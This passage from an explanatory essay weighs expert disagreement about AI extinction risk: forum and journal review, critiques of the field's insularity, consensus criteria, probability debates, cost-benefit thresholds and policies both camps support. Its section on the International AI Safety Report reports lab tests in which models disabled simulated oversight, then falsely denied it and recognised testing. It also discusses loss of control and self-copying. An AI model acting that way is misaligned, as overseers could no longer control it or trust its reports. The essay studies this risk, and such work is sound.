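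One of the report's authors agreed in the comments that the summary should have said "best matching", since reality might not fit any of the three scenarios exactly, but defended presenting the figures as probabilities. On 20 November the reader added the objection about vote shares to the original post. Another forum member then raised it with the institute and wrote a full explanation. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

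This took twelve days, and the objection, the defence and the correction are all public. A good reviewer might have caught the mistake before publication, but the report would have come out much later. The case also shows how much forums depend on luck and persistence. Someone had to read a long report closely, and the first reader said they had been unable to convince the institute without the other member's help.

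The institute did not accept the reader's other complaint, that even the "slow" scenario assumed AI close to human level. The author replied that some panellists thought the world had already reached that level, and the institute kept the scenario. Other forum readers had to decide for themselves which of the two complaints was right.

### From fieldwork to journal

The three main studies of expert opinion on extinction risk took between two and three years to appear in journals.

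| Study | Fieldwork | First public report | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| AI Impacts' survey of AI authors | October 2023 | 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk | April and May 2023 | March 2024 | December 2025 |

Reviewers aren't responsible for all of this delay, because researchers also need time to analyse, write and revise. But someone who read only journals would have known nothing of these results until 2025. When *Risk Analysis* published the adversarial collaboration, about a third of the period covered by its questions about 2030 had passed.

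Journal delays reduce the usefulness of forecasts and opinion surveys more than that of philosophical arguments. A survey of what researchers expect from AI starts to go out of date as soon as the next model appears, whereas Christensen's 2007 paper on the restaurant bill is as useful now as when he wrote it.

### "Democratising Risk" and the case against the forums

The best-known criticism of the community behind the extinction argument came from two of its own members. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that an approach they call techno-utopian has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines three beliefs:

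- technology could and should turn humans into something better (transhumanism)
- the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, including the well-being of people who don't yet exist (total utilitarianism)
- effects on the very distant future often matter more than effects on people alive now (strong longtermism)

Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader theory that includes utilitarianism. They also complain that these values are built into the definition of existential risk, since under some versions a peaceful world that stopped developing technology would count as a catastrophe. They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This would also prevent the press from reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate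 for existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, as it often has.

A small number of people funded the field. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, who all made fortunes in technology, had supported other institutions. Most of the researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

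People who share funders, cities and moral beliefs are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. This does not show that the risk is small, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct.

In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper and that it had gone through 28 versions. She said that senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Other members privately thanked her and her co-author but didn't want their names associated with the criticism. In her experience, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

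The post drew more than 300 comments. A commenter from Open Philanthropy welcomed the paper and said that whoever had warned of retaliation hadn't spoken for the organisation. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to fund detailed critiques of its ideas. The commenter's denial is weak evidence against retaliation, since a funder that did punish critics would probably deny it too. MacAskill's offer is somewhat stronger evidence, because critics could test it by asking for the money.

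Cremer said she didn't know whether the fears were justified. But fear of losing funding can keep people quiet even if no funder would withdraw it. In January 2023, another group of critics anonymously posted a long list of complaints, saying that signing it would put their careers and funding at risk.

Some commenters thought the paper wasn't very good. One said it tried to cover too much, often cited a source where it needed an argument, and failed to consider obvious replies, such as the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Cremer answered that the topics were connected, and that nobody held more orthodox papers to such a high standard. The same commenter thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm. Others objected that research is less likely to find the truth if funders judge it by its conclusions.

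This last disagreement affects how to interpret the community's opinions. A funder might sincerely reject a sceptical proposal because its arguments seem weak, but most people find arguments weaker when they dislike the conclusion. If this happened often, published research would lean towards concern even if nobody meant to suppress sceptical work.

Private vocabulary can make outsiders look ignorant when they don't know terms such as "instrumental convergence", even if, like many respondents to Field's survey, they accept the idea behind them. Insiders may also think they have answered an objection when they have only named it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field avoided some of academia's drawbacks by building its own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too.

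Members also defer a lot to a few prominent writers, and Cremer wanted the movement to stop glorifying them. *Ingroup Deference*, another forum post, points out that effective altruists share not only a goal but also an unusual set of beliefs, including beliefs about whether AI will kill everyone. It argues that, to a first approximation, it makes no sense for them to defer to each other's judgments.

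Parts of this case have weakened since 2021. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others began to pay for research. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. These funders have their own interests, but at least they differ. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field rarely considered stopping a dangerous technology, but Yudkowsky and Soares now say that nobody should build superintelligence.

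The field's membership has been slower to diversify. After a May 2023 workshop organised by the institutes where Cremer and Kemp had worked, some of the participants issued the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which said that the field still needed a greater variety of methods and perspectives.

### The case against relying on journals

Readers who ignore the forums and wait for journals face a delay, and no journal covers the whole question. Journals send an article on how neural networks acquire goals to machine-learning reviewers, one on engineered viruses to biologists, and one on the ethics of extinction to philosophers. Nobody has the job of checking whether the pieces fit together.

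Even neighbouring fields have little contact. In a network built from more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, most connections were within each field, and only a few fragile ones joined the two. Researchers in each field can reach a consensus without addressing the other field's best objections. Peer review may make this worse, because editors usually choose reviewers from the author's own field.

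Much of the relevant evidence also never reaches a journal. Companies describe their models' misbehaviour in blog posts and safety reports, and don't let outsiders examine all the underlying evidence. Someone who accepted only peer-reviewed evidence would know much less than the companies about what the latest systems do.

The growing number of papers has strained peer review. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. arXiv's moderators don't review papers in depth, but many of these papers go on to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are mostly unpaid.

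More submissions don't necessarily mean worse decisions, since the NeurIPS committees were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, although the number of papers had grown more than fivefold. But that result predates the surge in papers written with AI, and the conference had recruited thousands of extra reviewers. It is much harder to find more people who understand both machine learning and extinction risk.

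For years, the lack of journal articles was also poor evidence against the extinction argument. If academics had examined the argument and found it flawed, they would have published refutations. Instead they mostly ignored it. Working on it offered little chance of promotion, so they were probably about as likely to ignore it if it was sound as if it was flawed.

### What a consensus requires

People on both sides appeal to scientific consensus, but consensus requires more than a majority. If 60% of researchers accept a claim and 40% reject it, the question is still open, however large the survey. Even near-unanimity isn't enough if people agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence note, in discussing their own experiment, that two committees that judged papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and still choose the wrong ones.

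In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives three signs that people agree because they know something. The first is that they share standards of evidence, so they mean the same thing when they say a claim has support. The second is that several kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion. The third is that the people who agree are socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a common interest or prejudice explains their agreement.

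Human-caused climate change passes these tests. Thermometers, ocean measurements and shrinking glaciers all show warming. Satellites and weather balloons show that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. Scientists in countries with opposing interests, including major oil producers, accept the conclusion.

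Expert views on AI extinction risk are far from a consensus. Khlaaf and Soares don't share a standard of evidence, since Khlaaf wants claims that experiments could disprove and Soares is willing to rely on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Experiments on current models provide some support for a few premises of the argument for extinction risk, but no separate line of evidence supports its conclusion as a whole. People who agree with one another also tend to come from the same professional circles. These objections apply equally to a claimed consensus that the risk is negligible.

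### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio chaired that edition, and more than 30 people wrote it with advice from over 100 experts.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. The full draft then went to a panel of representatives from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, to a group of senior academics, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. China nominated a panel member, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not. The writers considered all the comments and made the final decisions about the text.

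The report's mix of contributors makes it less likely than a sceptic might expect to lean towards the views of Bengio, one of the most prominent people warning about extinction. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, who share his concern, but also Dietterich, who criticised AI Impacts' survey. Arvind Narayanan, another adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology".

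Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and its authors use terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The AI report's panel, by contrast, only gave technical advice. This protected the writers from political pressure, but it also means no government has committed itself to what they wrote. Bengio and colleagues add that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio.

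The report discusses extinction in its chapter on *loss of control*, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control need not involve extinction. According to the report, some experts find outcomes as severe as extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It concludes that the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain and its potential severity extreme.

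They trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and what access people will give them. This is close to the standard argument, but with more emphasis on deployment decisions. A system that can move money or rent computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Access is also the easiest of the three for governments to influence, since they could restrict it without first determining what goals an AI has.

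The chapter is more definite about the evidence. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so, and they were getting better at recognising when they were being tested. But they failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves and keep running on their own, so the writers saw no immediate risk. Their evidence comes mostly from 2025 and earlier, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it is hard to keep even a yearly report current.

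The report describes what "some experts" and "others" believe without giving the size of either group, so its wording would be equally accurate whether 10% or 90% of experts found extinction plausible. It also gives no probabilities for loss of control. This is an honest way to describe a dispute, but a reader who wants to know how opinion divides has to go back to the surveys.

Those surveys show no consensus in either direction. In AI Impacts' survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave extinction or a similar disaster a probability of 10% or more. Hardly any would have done so if researchers agreed that the danger was negligible, and nearly all would have if they agreed that it was grave. It is therefore an overstatement to say that science has shown AI to be an extinction threat or that scientists have dismissed the idea.

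Experts agree much more widely on narrower points. Coxon does not think today's systems could kill everyone, and hardly anyone else does. Many people who disagree about the size of the risk still want more research on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, published in July, lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its topics, but it is about what researchers should study, not how likely extinction is.

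## Deciding while the disagreement remains

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts still disagree, and leaving companies alone is one of the options. The textbook method is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause, then compare the result with the cost of prevention. Some critics think nobody has a probability estimate reliable enough for this method.

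### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to researchers or companies making them, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

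An *inductive* estimate comes from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI extinction, forecasters have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

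A *deductive* estimate comes from a trusted model. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large ones hit by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

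That leaves *subjective* estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a good forecasting record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

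This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, but it is less of a problem for larger estimates. By the same formula, it would take something like 600 forecasts under the first rule to detect a forecaster who never went below 20%, although the forecasts would still have to concern events similar enough to extinction.

### The number implicit in a decision

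Ezra Karger, who led the research on the 2022 forecasting tournament, defended numerical forecasts to Rodriguez and Harris by arguing that decision-makers already rely on implicit ones. People at congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone there says how big. A published figure gives people something definite to disagree with. Karger compares this with the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison gives extinction forecasts too much credit, since they can't be checked against results every year as inflation forecasts are.

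Narayanan and Kapoor also have implicit numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that a techno-optimist's p(doom) should be no higher than about 0.015%.

Their advice to governments also implies an estimate of the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A smoke alarm fails the second condition, because it is a waste of money in a house that will never catch fire. A government that followed this advice would reject every precaution whose only benefit was a lower chance of extinction, exactly as if it had put that chance at zero.

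Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former name. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked whether the same uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. He thought policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to treat 3% or 20% as a measurement, but a government that uses neither figure will still act as if some figure were true.

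### Belief and plausibility

A government could instead ask for more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The method separates randomness from ignorance, two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability combines.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them.

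- *Belief* is how far the evidence supports a claim. One side out of six definitely has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is how far the evidence leaves the claim open. Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6.

Someone who insisted on a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. That answer assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

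In general, Lohn divides 100% of an expert's confidence into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I):

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. If you looked at the hidden sides, the value of I would fall to zero and all three measures would be equal.

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. The worried group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration began with a median of 25%. An expert who gives that figure could mean that she has all the relevant evidence and a quarter of it points to catastrophe, in which case her belief and plausibility are both 25%. Or she could mean that she has almost no evidence, and the little she has splits one to three, with 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against. Her belief is then 0.1% and her plausibility 99.7%.

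Lohn also shows that the two groups in that study could have agreed on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, even though the worried group put its probability at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Suppose both groups put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%. If the sceptics put the evidence against it at 49.95% and the worried group put it at 0.15%, the formula gives exactly those two probabilities. The groups would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Nobody asked them for these separate estimates, so this is only a possibility, and the worried group's argument from the fate of other large mammals suggests that they did see more evidence for catastrophe than the sceptics did.

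The method still requires experts to guess. They now have to guess two numbers, and they have less practice with these than with probabilities. Their answers are also harder to combine. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and combines their views in several ways.

| What the experts' remaining confidence means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
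|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the weight on the experts agreeing that there will be a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and the weight on them agreeing that there won't be one is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest to total 100%, so the 3% becomes 3 ÷ 71, or 4.2%.

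Discarding conflict can produce absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% certain of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined result is 100% certainty that the patient has a tumour. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied answers and calls this an important shortcoming.

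Belief and plausibility can also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a ticket pays $60 if the die shows a star. If the probability of a star is 1/3, the ticket is worth $20, so it is worth buying for $15. With belief and plausibility, the ticket is worth somewhere between $10 and $40, which isn't enough to decide whether to pay $15.

Lohn suggests that high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive AI policy. Adopting such a policy on that basis alone would be a mistake, because almost any claim about a poorly understood subject is plausible in this sense. It may be just as plausible that restricting AI would cause a disaster. The method is more useful for finding out what experts disagree about. Lohn's modest practical advice is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

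### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence a government needs depends on what would happen if it were wrong. Nature's 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" dismissed extinction warnings as fearmongering and called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. It also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

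Many academics agreed with them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and focus on present problems. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* features a paper by ethicists who also criticised technology leaders for emphasising calamity.

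Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, have both directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they had an interest in the answer. They added that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive apps damage people's mental health, for example, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. But research money spent on one project can't be spent on another, and Nature's editors could say that present harms have the better claim to it because they are certain.

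Price and Connelly's main argument is about how much harm each kind of error would do, with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home someone with a life-threatening heart problem is much worse than an unnecessary blood test. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price and Connelly think anyone who dismisses it needs far stronger evidence than someone who raises it.

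They compare the situation to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at the company Thiokol warned that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

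Challenger is famous because the warning was right. A fair assessment of how often to heed warnings would also count the launches that officials delayed unnecessarily. The Thiokol engineers had also worked on the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligent AI. Price and Connelly acknowledge this difference.

One crude upper limit proposed for acceptable risk from AI is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly 1 in 10 million flights. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that rate. But a passenger who thinks a plane is unsafe can take another one, whereas a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation with a 5% risk of death. Accepting a higher risk from AI could be reasonable for a similar reason, since AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions.

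The opposing argument rests on that possibility. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present, because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. It also notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often cite, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. He wants regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve that margin.

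Narayanan and Kapoor also think one side should bear more of the burden of proof, but they put it on people who want restrictions. They are thinking of the courtroom, where the state must justify taking away someone's freedom, while Price and Connelly are thinking of the hospital. Both can be right about different policies, since requiring a company to report dangerous incidents is more like ordering a blood test, and banning it from training new models is more like a prison sentence.

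### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

The cost-of-error argument may justify too much. In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and says he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. Even if you put the chance that he can do this at one in a trillion, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives. So you should apparently hand over the wallet, and do the same for the next stranger who makes the same threat.

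Price answers in *Big bang, low bar* that we should rely on the expertise of whoever raises an alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second answer is better. If the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% were the chance of everyone dying, the expected death toll among people now alive would be about 10 million. Homeowners routinely insure against fires whose chance in a given year is hardly higher than 0.12%.

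The problem returns if we count everyone who might ever live. With a quadrillion future lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would outweigh the deaths of nearly a million people today. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe. A government can avoid this problem by counting only people now alive, since a one-in-a-billion risk to them is an expected loss of about eight lives.

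*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes conditions that an expected loss should meet before it influences a decision. Two of these are a trustworthy lower bound on the loss's probability and a search for other hypotheses with an equal or greater expected loss. AI extinction doesn't clearly meet the first, because even the sceptics' 0.12% is a guess. To meet the second, a government would have to ask how its own precautions might cause a catastrophe, perhaps by leaving AI development to a less careful country.

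### When the disagreement changes the decision

A government doesn't need the exact probability to make a decision. It only needs to know whether the probability is above the point at which a precaution becomes worth its cost:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ (loss × share of the risk it removes)

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones writes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Suppose a precaution would cost $10,000 per person in total and remove a tenth of the extinction risk. It would be worth its cost if that risk were above $10,000 ÷ ($10 million × 0.1), or 1%.

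The table applies this to the two groups' final medians from 2023 (20% and 0.12%), their simple average (10.1%), and the probability implied by the geometric mean of their odds (1.7%). It treats each figure as the chance that everyone dies and varies the cost of the precaution.

| Cost per person | Threshold | At 20% | At 10.1% | At 1.7% | At 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
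| $10,000 | 1% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| $50,000 | 5% | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| $250,000 | 25% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The disagreement does not affect whether to take the cheapest or the most expensive precautions. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%, the decision depends on whether the sceptics are right, but not on which rule the reader uses to pool the experts' estimates. If the threshold is 5%, the decision depends on the pooling rule.

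A reader who suspects that the sceptics are right may still have to favour the $10,000 precaution. If she thinks there is a 4.4% chance that the worried group's figure of 20% is correct, and a 95.6% chance that the sceptics' figure of 0.12% is, her overall estimate is about 1%. To reject the precaution on these grounds, she would have to be more than 95% confident in the sceptics.

Jones's own calculations support substantial spending. He values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year, though the justified amount depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States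 in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at higher figures. Even with inputs of 1%, which it treats as matching LeCun's low estimates, it finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year for ever to avoid the risk. That figure is an upper limit on what safety would be worth rather than a recommended budget, because it assumes the payment makes AI completely safe, which no real research programme can guarantee.

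The share of the risk that a precaution removes matters as much as the probability of extinction. If the $10,000 precaution removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, its threshold would rise to 100%, and even someone certain of extinction would only break even by paying for it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make extinction more likely, no estimate of the risk could justify restrictions as a defence against it, and a higher estimate would strengthen the case against them. People who argue about p(doom) often skip the question of how much a precaution would reduce the risk, although it may be easier to study than the probability.

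Forecasters may also assume that people will take the very precautions the forecasts are supposed to inform. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expected engineers to divert it, forecasters might put the risk of extinction close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Some of the forecasters who doubt that AI will cause mass deaths expect governments to step in after smaller disasters, so a government can't use their low estimates as a reason not to.

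### What opposed groups agree on

If precautions with small downsides are worth taking on almost any estimate of the danger, people who disagree about the danger should be able to agree on some of them, and they do. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on minimising AI's risks should have more priority than it did.

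Some of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration thought the risk was worryingly high even by their own low estimates. One said the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, because both were far above what anyone should accept. Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Karger that, since the disagreement was largely about timing, both sides' views supported many of the same precautions, with less urgency on one side.

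The most detailed agreement comes from people who had publicly argued for opposing views of the future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who had co-written the *AI 2027* scenario. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

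All of them think that nobody has solved how to align AI with human values, that research on it deserves investment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AIs autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have better legal protection. They also want governments to hire enough technical staff to follow the industry, and to watch for any company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI.

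These policies have held up better than the forecasts that accompanied them. In November 2025 all five thought that AI able to do virtually everything humans can would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 would look much like 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. Within a year AI was solving open mathematical problems, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now expect much faster progress. Audits and whistleblower protections would be useful under either forecast.

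The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) urged policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems, while continuing research on misalignment. It argued that they had plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's findings about AI's help with research at Anthropic have since undermined that argument, so anyone who accepted it should now want research on misalignment sooner.

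Agreement about a policy's direction can hide disagreement about its size. None of the five writers in Asterisk named a budget for alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the control over AI will come from methods other than alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that those methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which is a reason to spend far more on alignment. The five also did not endorse a halt to AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares want. Narayanan and Kapoor think even restrictions would backfire. A halt would give up or delay whatever good AI would have done, so it needs a much stronger justification than an audit does, and a government considering a halt has to judge how large the risk is.
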